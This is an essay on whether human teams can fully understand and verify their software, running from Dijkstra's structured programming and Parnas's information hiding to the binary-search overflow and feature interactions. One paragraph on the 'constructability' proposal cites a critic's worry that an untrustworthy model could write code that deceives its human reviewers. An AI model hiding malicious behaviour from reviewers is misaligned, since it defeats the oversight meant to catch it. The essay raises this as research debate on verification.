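# Whether software built by human teams is simple enough to be fully understood and verified by its builders

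## What it means to understand a program and what it means to verify it

Understanding a program depends on what people know about it, and verifying it means showing that it does what it should. It is possible to do one without the other. For most of the history of software, people have written a computer's instructions by hand, line by line, which makes it natural to claim that human teams must be able both to understand all of their software and to check that it is right.

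The claim is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She warned readers that the engine could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Lovelace meant this as a limit on the machine, but it is easy to read it as also implying that the makers know what they have ordered.

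Turing (1950) found that promise strange. He wrote that most of the programs people could put into a machine would make it do something nobody could make sense of. He also wrote that the teacher of a learning machine (such as today's trained neural networks) would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behavior to some extent.

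Ten years later the argument reached *Science*. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps long after it had finished its task. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied that same year that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", rare malfunctions aside, and that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's (extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Samuel still disapproved of the 1960 paper in his later *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, which contrasted it with another of Wiener's papers that he praised as level-headed.

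Samuel and Wiener were partly addressing different questions. Samuel was concerned with where a program's behaviour comes from, and Wiener with whether anybody knows about it in time. A programmer can be the only source of what a program does and still find out about it too late.

### Text and behaviour

Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language such as C or Java. Another program, the compiler, translates that text into compiled code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. Few programmers read compiled code, so a claim to understand a program is nearly always a claim to understand its source code, and it relies on some trust in the compiler.

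*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) compares a program with a wall. Physical forces act on a wall as soon as it is built, and an engineer can put weight on it to see whether it holds. A program does nothing until a computer runs it, and running it is sometimes the worst way to find out what it does. The paper's example is `rm -rf ~`, a command that deletes everything in the user's home directory, which is better learned from the manual than by running it.

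The state of a running program is the contents of its memory together with the point it has reached in its instructions. The state space is the set of all the states the program could be in, and it grows very fast as the program uses more memory. A single line of code may handle two whole numbers of 32 binary digits each, and those two numbers alone allow 2^64 combinations, about 18 billion billion. A computer that examined a billion combinations every second would need about 585 years to examine them all.

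To predict what a program will do from its text, a reader must also know the rules of the language. Bernardi and colleagues compare two almost identical programs, one in the language Haskell and one in OCaml, for the factorial, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to a given one. For 30, the Haskell version gives the correct answer, which has 33 digits, while the OCaml version gives 458793068007522304 with no warning. OCaml's ordinary whole numbers have a fixed number of binary digits, and when a result needs more, the highest digits are dropped. On a 64-bit machine, the OCaml program is right up to 20 and wrong from 21 onwards. Someone who knows the mathematics but not that rule could follow every word of the program and still be mistaken about what it does.

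Programmers keep programs manageable by dividing them into modules. Each module has an interface, an agreed description of what it does, so that programmers can use it in other parts of the program without knowing how it works inside. For example, the interface of a sorting module might be "takes a list of numbers and returns the same numbers in ascending order". The module's programmers can change the sorting method without telling anyone, as long as the description stays true.

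### Local and full understanding

Full understanding of a program is the ability to say, for any input and any state the program can reach, what it will do and why. Local understanding is the same ability for one function or module, taking for granted what the rest of the system does. (A function is a named piece of code that does one job, often a dozen lines or so.)

Programmers commonly understand small parts of a program. In *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson expect an expert who reads a single function of average complexity to follow every possible path through it, grasp what each variable means, and predict the output for a given input. They don't think one person can understand a large system that way. Above the function they place classes (functions grouped with the data they share), then packages, subsystems and the whole system. At these higher levels,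 they argue, the reader needs abstractions and concepts that the code does not necessarily contain. Their interviews with 11 experienced practitioners and a later survey are good evidence of how people cope with large systems, but cannot show what a patient reader with unlimited time could achieve. On that point, they argue from the sheer volume of code.

Fully understanding a program means being able to work out the consequences of its code when asked, though logic limits how far anyone can do this for programs in general. It does not require knowing every consequence in advance. Turing attributed the belief that machines cannot surprise us to the false assumption that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

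How well someone can understand a program depends a good deal on whether they can see inside it. Levy and Feitelson distinguish white-box understanding, which includes how a part works, from black-box understanding, which covers only what the part does for its users. Turing gave an example of how little people can learn about even a small program from its behaviour alone. He had put a program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number not yet tried. Someone with the text of the program could presumably have worked out any reply by hand.

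### Specification, testing and proof

Verifying a program means checking it against a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Writing a specification is harder than it looks. If the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it. The author must also require that the output contain exactly the items of the input. The code won't reveal that this requirement is missing, so the author has to know what people want the function for.

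Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what the specification requires. Each test shows whether the program is correct in one case. Bernardi and colleagues point out that tests are also software and can have faults. They cite a fault in Amazon's database DynamoDB that design reviewers, code reviewers and testers all missed.

Fuzzing means running a program on very many machine-generated inputs and checking for crashes. It is well suited to finding vulnerabilities, the flaws an attacker could use to make a program do what it should not, because attackers also send inputs that no programmer had in mind. But a fuzzer will miss a program that gives a wrong answer without crashing, like the OCaml factorial, unless somebody has also given it a way to check whether answers are right.

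A proof covers all of a program's cases at once, while a test covers only one. In a quiz on the website of Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, readers saw several faulty programs for the same task, and a single failing case was enough to show that each was wrong. For the sixth version, the question was whether readers could find an argument that it was correct, because no number of successful cases would have proved it.

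Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, meets a stated specification on every input the proof covers. Such proofs are long and tedious, so people write them with a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean that checks each step. The proof assistant does not check whether the proof's assumptions hold in the world, such as that the processor works as its manual describes, that the compiler translates the program correctly, and that the model of the environment resembles the real one. If one of these assumptions is false, the program can fail even when every step of the proof is valid.

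Understanding and formal verification come apart in both directions, as four invented cases show.

| | Nobody has verified it | Someone has verified it |
|---|---|---|
| People understand it | A short script that its author can trace by hand, with no written specification | A small sorting function that its author can explain line by line, with a machine-checked proof |
| Nobody understands it | An old payroll system that passes its tests and whose authors have all left | Code that a tool generated together with a proof; the proof assistant accepts the proof, and no person has read either |

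A program can be verified without being understood (the bottom right-hand case) because checking a proof is mechanical, and a person who wants to rely on the result needs to understand the specification and the assumptions but not the code. The top left-hand case is common, since most programmers have written something they understood completely and never proved anything about.

### A search that two experts got wrong

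Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list. It keeps two markers, `low` and `high`, at the ends of the stretch where the entry could still be. It checks the entry halfway between them, moves one marker to exclude the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. A list of a billion entries takes about 30 checks. The line `mid = (low + high) / 2` computes the halfway point.

Jon Bentley, who taught algorithms at Carnegie Mellon University, used binary search, a small program, to teach careful reasoning. He wrote about correct programs in a column for Communications of the ACM in December 1983 and in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986), where he argued that his binary search was correct and then tested it. By Bentley's account, the first binary search was published in 1946, but the first that worked for lists of every length did not appear until 1962.

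Twenty years after the book, *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported that Bentley's program was faulty after all, in the line that computes the midpoint. Joshua Bloch had attended Bentley's first algorithms lecture as a doctoral student, and the binary search he wrote for Java's standard library contained the same fault. That version had been in use for about nine years before it broke somebody's program and a report reached Sun, the company behind Java.

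The program fails when the numbers get too large. In Java an ordinary whole number has 32 binary digits and can be no larger than 2,147,483,647 (2^31 - 1). Take a list of 1.5 billion entries, numbered from 0 to 1,499,999,999. The first midpoint is 749,999,999. If the entry lies in the lower half, the search works correctly. If it lies in the upper half, `low` moves to 750,000,000, and adding that to the last position, 1,499,999,999, gives 2,249,999,999. This exceeds the limit and wraps round to -2,044,967,297, so the next midpoint is about minus one billion. When the program tries to read the entry at that position, Java stops with an error; in C the result is unpredictable.

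Bloch says the failure can occur in lists of 2^30 entries (about a billion) or more. The smallest list that can fail actually has 2^30 + 1 entries, because with exactly 2^30 the largest possible sum is 2^31 - 2, which just fits.

Readers missed the fault because they saw a plus sign and a division by two and read them as an average, which is what Bentley's own commentary called the result. Their local understanding of the function was complete, except for what the plus sign does to very large numbers. Testers missed it because they had no lists long enough to trigger it. A billion 32-bit numbers fill about four gigabytes of memory, and Bloch calls such a list inconceivable in the 1980s. Fuzzing would very likely have missed the fault too, since a fuzzer tries a great many inputs quickly and would hardly have tried lists of a billion entries.

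The reasoning about the search in Bentley's proof was sound. At each step, if the entry is in the list at all, it lies between `low` and `high`, and the range between them keeps shrinking. This holds for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but the proof wrongly assumed that the computer's integers have none either. If Bentley had included the 32-bit limit in his model, he could not have justified the midpoint line, because he would have had to show that `low + high` never exceeds 2^31 - 1, which is false unless the length of the list is capped.

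Bloch took this as a lesson in humility, since even the smallest piece of code is hard to get right and a proof does not remove the need to test. That is sound advice in general, though in this case testing had missed the error for the same two decades as the proof. Factor Language Blog's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) instead blames the languages, since the overflow arises only where a language uses the machine's own arithmetic. In a language whose whole numbers grow as needed, like those in the Haskell factorial, the midpoint line is correct and Bentley's argument holds. The second diagnosis is more exact because it traces the error to the difference between the arithmetic the program assumes and the arithmetic the machine performs, which people reading the code or checking the proof were not examining.

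The fix is to write `low + (high - low) / 2`, in which no intermediate value exceeds `high`. Because C and C++ lack an operator that Java has, Bloch offered a different line for them. He corrected that line in February 2008, some twenty months after publishing it, because Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed out that the C standard did not guarantee it would work. Bloch's fix for the overflow relied on another overflow, whose result the standard leaves undefined.

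Samuel could fairly have cited this fault as evidence for his view, since the program did exactly what its author had told it to do, but Wiener could also have cited it, since the author didn't discover it until nine years later.

### From one function to a whole system

Bloch's function is 17 lines long. Levy and Feitelson mention an engineer named Kulkarni who set out to understand a system of 500,000 lines, nearly 30,000 times as long, in order to reuse it. At a minute a line, reading it once would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Kulkarni instead looked for the most important parts and ended with about 25,000 lines that were critical to understanding the rest. Reading those at the same pace would take about ten weeks. The Linux kernel and the major web browsers are each many times larger than the system Kulkarni studied.

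Turing had already guessed how much program a machine would need to play his imitation game well, in which it has to pass for a human in written conversation. He wrote about a thousand binary digits of program a day, and calculated that at that rate about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed building a simpler machine and teaching it. This led him to the point that the teacher would not quite know what was going on inside the machine.

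## The case that builders can understand what they build if they design for it

Turing took the size of the program as given when he estimated that sixty people would need fifty years to write it. Edsger Dijkstra, Tony Hoare and Niklaus Wirth, three computer scientists who had all built compilers, thought that builders should choose a program's size and structure with their own limits in mind. They claimed only that for almost any task there is some program that people can understand, and that builders should write that one.

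### Dijkstra's arithmetic

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, thought that somebody has to look at how a program works to establish that it is correct. He compared programs to a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two numbers of 27 binary digits each. Trying every possible pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so it had to get all of them right. Testing from the outside could not establish that, so somebody had to look at how the circuit worked.

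He then asked what happens when a program has many parts. If each of N parts is right with probability p, and errors in different parts are independent, the probability P that the whole program is right is

P = p^N

With 1,000 parts that are each 99 percent likely to be right, P is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, which is one chance in 23,000. On average, ten of the parts are wrong. To give the whole program a 90 percent chance of being right, the builders would have to reduce the error rate to about one part in 9,500.

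Dijkstra wrote that if each of a program's N parts has probability p of being correct, the probability that the whole program is correct is "something like" p^N. The formula is rough because errors are not independent (a programmer who misunderstands one rule of a language will repeat the mistake in many places) and because parts that are each correct can still fail to fit together. But it is enough to show that a level of care that is ample for a small program is far too little for a large one.

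Dijkstra concluded that a programmer must supply a convincing demonstration that a program is correct along with the program itself, and must therefore write the program in a form that allows such a demonstration. In *Structured programming*, he asked which kinds of program people can prove correct "without undue labour, even if the programs get large", rather than how to prove a given program correct.

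### A program shaped like its proof

Dijkstra limited himself to three ways of combining instructions: running them in order, choosing between them, and repeating them. He ruled out jumps from any point in a program to any other. Each piece of the program then has one way in and one way out, and a reader who knows what a piece achieves can ignore what goes on inside it.

One of his examples finds the remainder of dividing a whole number `a` by another, `d`. The program sets `r` to `a` and `dd` to `d`, then doubles `dd` until it is larger than `r`. It then halves `dd` repeatedly until it is back to `d`, and after each halving it subtracts `dd` from `r` if `dd` is no larger than `r`. To divide 50 by 7, it doubles `dd` from 7 to 14, 28 and 56. Halving then gives 28, 14 and 7, and subtracting each in turn from 50 leaves 22, then 8, then 1, which is the remainder.

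The proof depends on `r` being smaller than `dd` before each repetition. After the program halves `dd`, `r is smaller than twice `dd`. If `dd` is no larger than `r`, the program subtracts it, which leaves `r` smaller than `dd`. Otherwise `r` is already smaller than `dd`. The program only ever subtracts multiples of `d`, which cannot change the remainder, so when `dd` is back down to `d`, `r` is the answer. The reader has to check these two cases only once, because the argument holds for any number of repetitions.

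The proof also depends on the machine's arithmetic. Dijkstra wrote that it needs exact whole-number arithmetic from 0 to 2`a`, because doubling can take `dd` that far. He thus avoided the mistake Bentley later made with binary search. Java's 32-bit integers meet this condition for values of `a` up to 1,073,741,823.

Dijkstra wanted the effort of understanding a program to grow only in proportion to its length. *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture, mentioned a supposed law that the effort grows with the square of the length, so a program 100 times as long would take 10,000 times the effort instead of 100 times. He had looked for a reason why the law should be true and had not found one. That is weak evidence for proportional growth, which he presented as an assumption that experience had not yet disproved. His worked examples were a few lines long, and he had opened the earlier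 *Notes* with a warning that things differing in size by a factor of a hundred are "utterly incomparable".

Dijkstra also predicted in the lecture that well before the end of the 1970s, programmers would be able to build the systems they were then struggling with for a few percent of the labour and almost without bugs, but this did not happen. In his own Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) feared that the industry was repeating the mistakes of the past twenty years on an even larger scale. Dijkstra had expected resistance, mainly from universities and from users attached to their old programs, so his prediction may have failed more because people were unwilling to adopt his method than because the method does not work.

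### How modules cut the work

Hoare discovered that Turing had explained the principle behind such proofs in an early talk about checking a large program. If someone adds up a column of long numbers and writes down only the answer, a checker has to redo the whole sum in one sitting. If the person also writes down the total for each column of digits, and the carries, the checker can check each column separately.

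Interfaces do the same for modules. Suppose a program has 10 modules, and each can be in any of 1,000 states. If every module can affect every other, a reader may have to consider all 1,000^10, or 10^30, combinations. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 30 trillion years. If the modules affect one another only through their interfaces, the reader can check each module against its own interface while assuming that the others keep to theirs. That leaves 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 states to check, plus the interfaces. In general, N modules of k states each require about N × k checks instead of k^N. Adding an eleventh module therefore adds only 1,000 states and one interface to the work, instead of multiplying it by 1,000.

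The running program can still be in a vast number of states. The reader can ignore most of the combinations only because the interfaces prevent them from having any effect. The number of interfaces can also grow quickly. Ten modules form 45 pairs and 1,000 form nearly half a million, so builders have to keep most modules from interacting.

### Two ways to divide an index program

Parnas (1972) argued in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* that the success of a modular program depends on where its builders divide it. He observed that the systems people most often cited as troubled were already highly modular, so dividing a program into modules is not enough by itself.

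His example is a program that indexes lines of text, such as titles. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, then prints all the resulting versions, along with the original, in alphabetical order. From "The Humble Programmer" it makes "Humble Programmer The" and "Programmer The Humble", so a reader can find the title under any of its words.

Most programmers would divide this program by its steps. One module reads the lines into memory, others produce the shifted versions, sort them and print them, and a master module runs the rest in order. The modules share tables in memory, so they all depend on how those tables are laid out. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision from the others, an approach he called information hiding. One module stores the lines, and only that module uses its tables directly. The others call a function that returns, for instance,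 the third character of the second word of line five.

Parnas listed five decisions that the builders might later want to change, and traced how far each change would spread.

| Decision to change | Modules follow the steps | Modules hide decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | One module changes | One module changes |
| Keeping all the lines in main memory | Every module changes | Only line storage changes |
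| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module changes | Only line storage changes |
| Keeping an index of the shifted versions, not full copies | Shifting, sorting and printing change | Only shifting changes |
| Sorting everything at once, before printing | Sorting changes, and printing relies on a finished list | Only sorting changes |

The two designs could produce identical compiled code, but they differ in what people have to know to understand them. To understand the printing module in the first design, a reader must know something about reading, shifting and sorting, because those steps are the reason the tables are laid out as they are. Parnas concluded that this system "will only be comprehensible as a whole". He wrote that it was his subjective judgment that the second design avoids this problem. His list of changes is firmer evidence, since anyone can trace them.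 However, the program is small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, and a large system may not divide so neatly.

Hiding decisions is also hard to do well. Parnas found that he had specified the order in which the shifting module supplies its versions. The other modules did not need that order, and specifying it ruled out some simpler designs. Hiding decisions can slow a program down too, because the modules call each other so often. Parnas wanted a tool that would merge such calls into the surrounding code, and many compilers now do this.

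In *Understanding how software works*, the software architect Sebastian Hans (2026) defends a present-day version of this idea. He works on top of many layers of software and hardware that he has never studied. Each layer has a specification, so he rarely needs to look inside, and each translates his code predictably, so he or another expert can find the cause when something goes wrong. On this account, understanding software partly means being able to find out how it works when necessary. Hans argues that programmers lose this ability when a language model writes their code, because the step from an English request to a program is neither specified nor predictable. The resulting program is still in an ordinary programming language, though, so someone can read it.

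### Hoare's rule for his programmers

An interface has to cover every way modules can affect each other, including their use of memory. Hoare learned this in the 1960s at Elliott Brothers, a British computer manufacturer, where he was responsible for a large set of system programs for the Elliott 503 computer. Each programmer expected some other part of the system to allocate the main memory. Nobody had added up how much memory the company's own programs would use, and they filled it, leaving no room for the customers' programs.

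The team concentrated on one part of the project, a new compiler, and finished it on schedule, but it was too slow to deliver. It translated two characters a second, compared with about a thousand for the old compiler, because it spent its time moving data between main memory and a slower store. A few weeks of work raised the speed to eight characters a second. The company then abandoned the whole project, which had taken more than thirty person-years.

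Several managers told Hoare what they thought had gone wrong. The most senior said, "You let your programmers do things which you yourself do not understand." Hoare thought this absurd at first, because he believed no one person could understand such a large product, but he later decided the manager was right. He divided his forty or so programmers into small teams, each serving customers with similar machines, refused any feature that would take more than three months, and allowed nothing that he did not understand himself. The teams began to deliver software on the promised dates, and within a year the group had recovered. We cannot tell from Hoare's account how much of the recovery came from his understanding, because smaller teams and shorter jobs would probably have helped anyway.

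In October 1965, before the recovery began, Hoare watched a committee of language experts choose an ambitious design over a simpler one. He and his senior programmers had met a week earlier to work out why their project failed. He drew his best-known conclusion from the committee's choice. He said that one way to design software is to make it so simple that there are "obviously no deficiencies", and the other is to make it so complicated that there are "no obvious deficiencies". A reader can see that the simple design has nothing wrong with it, but the complicated one may have faults that the reader fails to see. Hoare thought the first way was far more difficult.

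Design faults can be hard to see even in a program as short as binary search. Bentley's version seemed simple enough to be obviously correct for twenty years, but it contained an error. Hoare had adopted a principle for his earlier, successful compiler that addresses this problem: every program it accepted had to give either a result or an error message that a programmer could understand from the source code alone. Java follows this principle for positions in a list but not for ordinary addition. The faulty search therefore added two positions, silently wrapped round to a wrong result, and stopped with an error only when it used that result as a position.

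### Whole systems small enough to read

Wirth tried to show that the approach works for more than small examples. His 1995 paper *A Plea for Lean Software* described Oberon, a complete system for desktop computers that he and Jürg Gutknecht wrote between 1986 and 1989 in about five person-years. It had a file system, a window manager, networking, a compiler, and editors for text and graphics. The core, including the compiler and an editor, fitted into less than 200 kilobytes, and a single book explained the whole system and printed the source code of every module. People had been using Oberon since 1989 to prepare documents, develop software and design circuits.

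Much of the saving came from leaving out features. The basic system's interface was entirely text. Users ran a command by clicking its name wherever it appeared on the screen, so a short text listing some command names could serve as a menu without special menu software. Wirth and Gutknecht also designed their own programming language, taking one of Wirth's earlier languages and removing features they considered inessential or unsafe.

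Wirth concluded that people should probably not build a system unless one individual understands all of it, "or at least to a significant degree of detail". Mark Bernstein replied in a note on his website, also called *A Plea For Lean Software*, that much depends on what "understood" means, and asked whether Shakespeare understood *Hamlet*. Wirth's sentence contains two standards. Understanding all of Oberon would be full understanding, whereas understanding it to a significant degree of detail might mean local understanding of many modules and a fair idea of how they fit together. The book makes full understanding possible for a determined reader, but the lower standard is much easier to reach.

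A group around Alan Kay, one of the pioneers of the personal computer, later set a stricter target. Its first-year report, *STEPS Toward The Reinvention of Programming* (2007), set the aim of cutting the code in a system by a factor of 100, 1,000, 10,000 or more, under the motto "We make, not just to have, but to know". In *STEPS Toward Expressive Programming Systems*, Amelang, Freudenberg and colleagues (2011) limited themselves to 20,000 lines for everything in personal computing, from the word processor down to the code that drives the processor. At 50 lines a page, 20,000 lines fill one 400-page book, whereas they calculated that a system of 100 million lines would fill 5,000.

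For each area, such as graphics, they looked for the underlying mathematics, designed a small language for writing it, and wrote the program in that language. All of the system's graphics took 457 lines, which they estimated was less than a hundredth of the size of comparable systems. By October 2011, in the fifth year of the six-year project, they had a working system named Frank and used it to write their annual report.

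The code was still under 20,000 lines at that point, but Frank also needed temporary supporting software that the group had not yet managed to remove. The group accepted that it could make only relative comparisons until then. Some of the networking was also unfinished. Even with a finished system, a fair comparison would be difficult. For example, the group replaced the web with a simpler design of its own, which presumably spared it much of the code that an ordinary browser needs to handle the existing web. A line count also leaves out the time a reader spends learning the special languages.

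Amelang and colleagues were surprised by how much they achieved just by taking ordinary care over modules and their boundaries, much as Parnas had recommended. They thought parts built this way would become harder to extend as the system grew, and that the parts built on mathematics were the easiest to understand.

### Artificial intelligence in plain code

A 2024 proposal in AI safety, called constructability, applies the same approach to artificial intelligence. A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training, not by programmers. Under constructability, language models would instead write AI systems as ordinary code, with small neural networks only for narrow tasks. Each change would have to pass human review and automated tests, as software teams already require. The proposal's supporters cite the chess program Stockfish, which played at a superhuman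 level without neural networks until 2020 and grew much stronger over the years while its code stayed about the same length.

They also built a prototype that recognises one kind of flower in photographs by combining small networks, including one for petals and one for the disk in the middle. It was right about 75 percent of the time on a test where guessing would score 50 percent. A conventionally trained network scored 92 percent. The supporters regard it as an open question whether abilities like this can be divided into separate parts or need a network in which everything connects to everything else.

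One critic said that reviewers might not catch code that a capable and untrustworthy model had written to deceive them. Programmers have held contests to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and a reviewer would need to be able to catch every bug to be sure of catching all of it. The critic suggested strict rules about what the code may contain, such as requiring every loop to have a limit that a checking tool can confirm. Another critic wanted a demonstration with text as well as pictures.

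The size of such a system may be a bigger problem. The supporters estimated that a person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million, which at ten lines of code each would come to 100 million lines. Amelang and colleagues used that size as their example of software "beyond human scale". Nobody could read the whole of such a system, though reviewers could read any part of it, and perhaps that would be enough to make it safer than a network.

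### Features and the choice of complexity

Most builders work for customers, whose feature requests often require information that an interface hides. Suppose users of Parnas's index want it to mark where each original line begins. For "Programmer The Humble", the printing module now needs the information that the line began with "The", so the builders may have to add a function to the shifting module's interface. One such addition does little harm, but fifty may expose most of what the module was meant to hide.

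Wirth thought that vendors adopted almost any feature users wanted, whether or not it suited the original design. He blamed time pressure even more, since the first product on the market tends to beat a better one that arrives later. Hoare had seen large sponsors push through languages that he considered too complicated to be safe. He said that money could get almost anything built and sold but could not buy reliability, which required "the pursuit of the utmost simplicity".

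They answer that somebody chooses this complexity. Wirth distinguished the complexity inherent in a problem from the "self-inflicted" kind. He wrote that programmers could fit a text editor into 8,000 bytes around 1970, and that by 1995 editors took a hundred times as much for the same basic job of inserting, deleting and moving text. Hoare's customers at Elliott Brothers gave this view some support. When the company told them that the promised software would never arrive, they said they would not have known how to use its more sophisticated features anyway.

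But the builders are often not the people who choose which features to include. A company that refuses to add features may lose customers to one that adds them, even if everyone would be better off with simpler software. It is also not always clear which features are unnecessary. Wirth counted overlapping windows and icons as merely nice to have, but few users today would want to give them up. Some of the complexity also comes from the task itself, and Fred Brooks, a software engineer who had managed very large projects at IBM, called that part essential.

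Builders also make the choice indirectly when they use other people's code. Bert Hubert's *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* repeated Wirth's argument and asked whether companies know what code they are shipping. Attackers had broken into products of the security company Barracuda through another supplier's library, which ran code hidden in the Excel files it was supposed to scan.

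Where reliability matters more than features, some builders have deliberately kept their software small. One example is seL4, an operating-system core that has been proved correct. Another is SPARK, a simple subset of Ada, the language that the US Department of Defense sponsored and Hoare criticised in his lecture. Hoare had urged the Department to prune Ada to a safe subset, but its sponsors had declared that there would be no subsets. Peter Amey (2002), of the British software firm Praxis, wrote that the lecture had influenced the decision to create SPARK.

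## The case that large systems outgrow their builders

Few builders keep their software as small as seL4 or SPARK programs. Most software gains features for decades, passes from one developer to another and runs on many machines at once. Several writers have argued that such a system eventually becomes too complex for its builders to fully understand and verify, however careful they were at the start. Their reasons differ, and some are much stronger than others.

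### Programs with many authors

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, disputed the popular belief that computers can do only what people program them to do. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* (1967), he argued that the belief comes from confusing form with content. A programmer must follow the language's grammar exactly but can use it to express a vague or half-understood idea.

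Minsky thought the problem would grow as people improved programs by patching them. A programmer who keeps adding fixes that seem to work loses track of the details and begins to hope, rather than know, that the program will work. Minsky expected several programmers to work on one program from separate terminals, each testing it on different examples and changing it independently. The program might improve without any of them understanding all of it. It would then be misleading to say that the program does only what its programmer told it to, because it would have no single programmer.

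Suppose a bank's loan program refuses anyone who has moved house in the past year. Years later, another programmer makes it record every corrected address as a move. The bank now refuses people because a clerk mistyped their street and the error was corrected. Samuel would still be right that people put in everything that comes out. But although each programmer could explain their own change, neither chose this result, and there may be nobody who can tell a customer the reason for the refusal.

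Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that many large systems were already beyond their builders' understanding. In the chapter "Incomprehensible Programs", he wrote that teams built these systems over many years, and that most of the original programmers had left by the time anyone used them. He worried most about responsibility, because officials were acting on the results of rules that nobody could state, and nobody dared to change the programs much in case they stopped working.

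Both men describe how people lose an understanding that they or their colleagues once had, but neither shows that the loss was inevitable. Somebody could explain each change to the loan program when it was made, and a bank that paid people to trace how the changes combine could find the clash.

### No two parts alike

Brooks argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that software is more complex for its size than perhaps anything else people make. His reason, that no two parts of it are alike, would apply even to a program with a single careful author. A longer brick wall is mostly more of the same, but programmers who notice two similar pieces of code merge them into one, so a program ten times as long contains far more different things to understand. The parts of a program also affect each other, so Brooks expected complexity to grow much faster than size.

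In "No Silver Bullet," Fred Brooks called complexity essential when it comes from the problem and accidental when it comes from the tools. Much essential complexity comes from rules that other people made. A payroll program has to follow the tax laws everywhere the company has staff, and redesigning the program can't simplify those laws. Physicists made progress by leaving details out of their models, but a payroll program that leaves out the overtime rules pays people the wrong wages.

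How much builders gain by removing accidental complexity depends on how much of the complexity is essential. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, removing it entirely makes builders 1/(1 − *a*) times as productive, which is twice as productive if the share is half and ten times only if it is nine-tenths. Brooks believed that the essential part was the hard part, but he did not measure it. Amelang and colleagues' very short graphics code suggests that the accidental share can be very large. But their project also supports Brooks, because it left out the existing web and so avoided the web's essential complexity without removing it.

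In *Sorting out Software Complexity*, Robert Glass, a writer on software practice, cited a 1979 experiment by S. N. Woodfield for the rule that when a problem becomes 25 percent more complex, its solution becomes 100 percent more complex. Glass called this exponential growth, but if the rule holds at every size, the solution's complexity grows roughly as the problem's complexity to the power 3.1, which is steep but far less steep than exponential growth. A problem twice as complex then needs a solution about 8.6 times as complex. One experiment is weak evidence for applying the rule to large systems. Glass also repeated a claim that each original requirement leads to 50 or more design requirements, but admitted that he could not trace the claim's source.

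### Features that touch every other feature

Two features that work well separately can conflict. Call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives during a conversation, and call forwarding on busy sends that second call to another number. If a customer has both, the telephone company must decide which one applies, because neither feature's description covers the conflict.

A product with 50 features has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs that might conflict like this, and 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples. At ten minutes each, a full-time tester would need about five weeks for the pairs and more than a year and a half for the triples. A 51st feature adds another 50 pairs and 1,225 triples. If users can turn each of the 50 features on or off, there are 2^50 possible combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion.

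Most of these combinations are harmless. A spelling checker has little to do with the choice of paper size, and information hiding keeps many other features from affecting each other. Cao (2026), in *Agentic Software*, claims that modules and interfaces reduce the growth of complexity only by a constant factor, but his formula counts every way the components could be connected. Builders choose only one, and the earlier calculation with ten modules shows how much work a good choice can save.

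The harder cases are features that no interface can contain. In *Wicked features*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke gives them that name because developers have to consider them whenever they build any other feature. Adding a new type of user is wicked in this sense, and so is offering a version that customers run on their own machines. Attaching images to the items in a to-do list isn't, though it may be a lot of work.

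Suppose a company sells its product in two forms, hosted or self-hosted, on four plans, in three legal regions and to three types of user. Each feature then has 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 72 cases, and 50 features have 3,600. An ordinary new feature adds 72 cases, but a fifth plan adds 900, because it adds 18 cases to each of the 50 features.

In *Nobody knows how large software products work* (2025), Goedecke says that companies with large software products often cannot answer basic questions about what they sell. If someone asks whether a self-hosted business customer in the European Union can use a certain feature, an engineer may have to read the code or experiment to find out. Companies accept this because each awkward feature brings in customers they would otherwise lose. Goedecke is reporting his own experience, and direct measurements of what developers know would be stronger evidence. Still,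 Tun, Chapman and colleagues also observe in *A framework for developing feature-rich software systems* (2009) that many systems break when developers add features.

### Change that outpaces reading

Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady studied successive releases of OS/360, the IBM operating system whose development Brooks had managed. Brooks reported in *The Mythical Man-Month* that they found the number of modules grew by a steady amount with each release, while the number of modules that each release affected grew exponentially. Lehman later stated, as his law of increasing complexity, that a program becomes more complex as people keep changing it, unless they work to prevent this.

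Lehman applied his law to programs whose users' needs keep changing. A program that only has to sort numbers can stay as it is. The law also doesn't apply when builders work to simplify a program, but they often put this work off because it gives customers no new features.

A system can also grow faster than one person can read it. Goedecke's *In defense of not understanding your codebase* notes that the compiler GCC had about 100,000 lines in 1987 and over 14 million in 2015. It grew by an average of nearly 500,000 lines a year. Someone who read a line a minute, full time, would get through about 120,000 lines a year and fall further behind every year. A team of five could keep up with the new lines, but each member would know only a part, and much of the old code would have changed since they read it.

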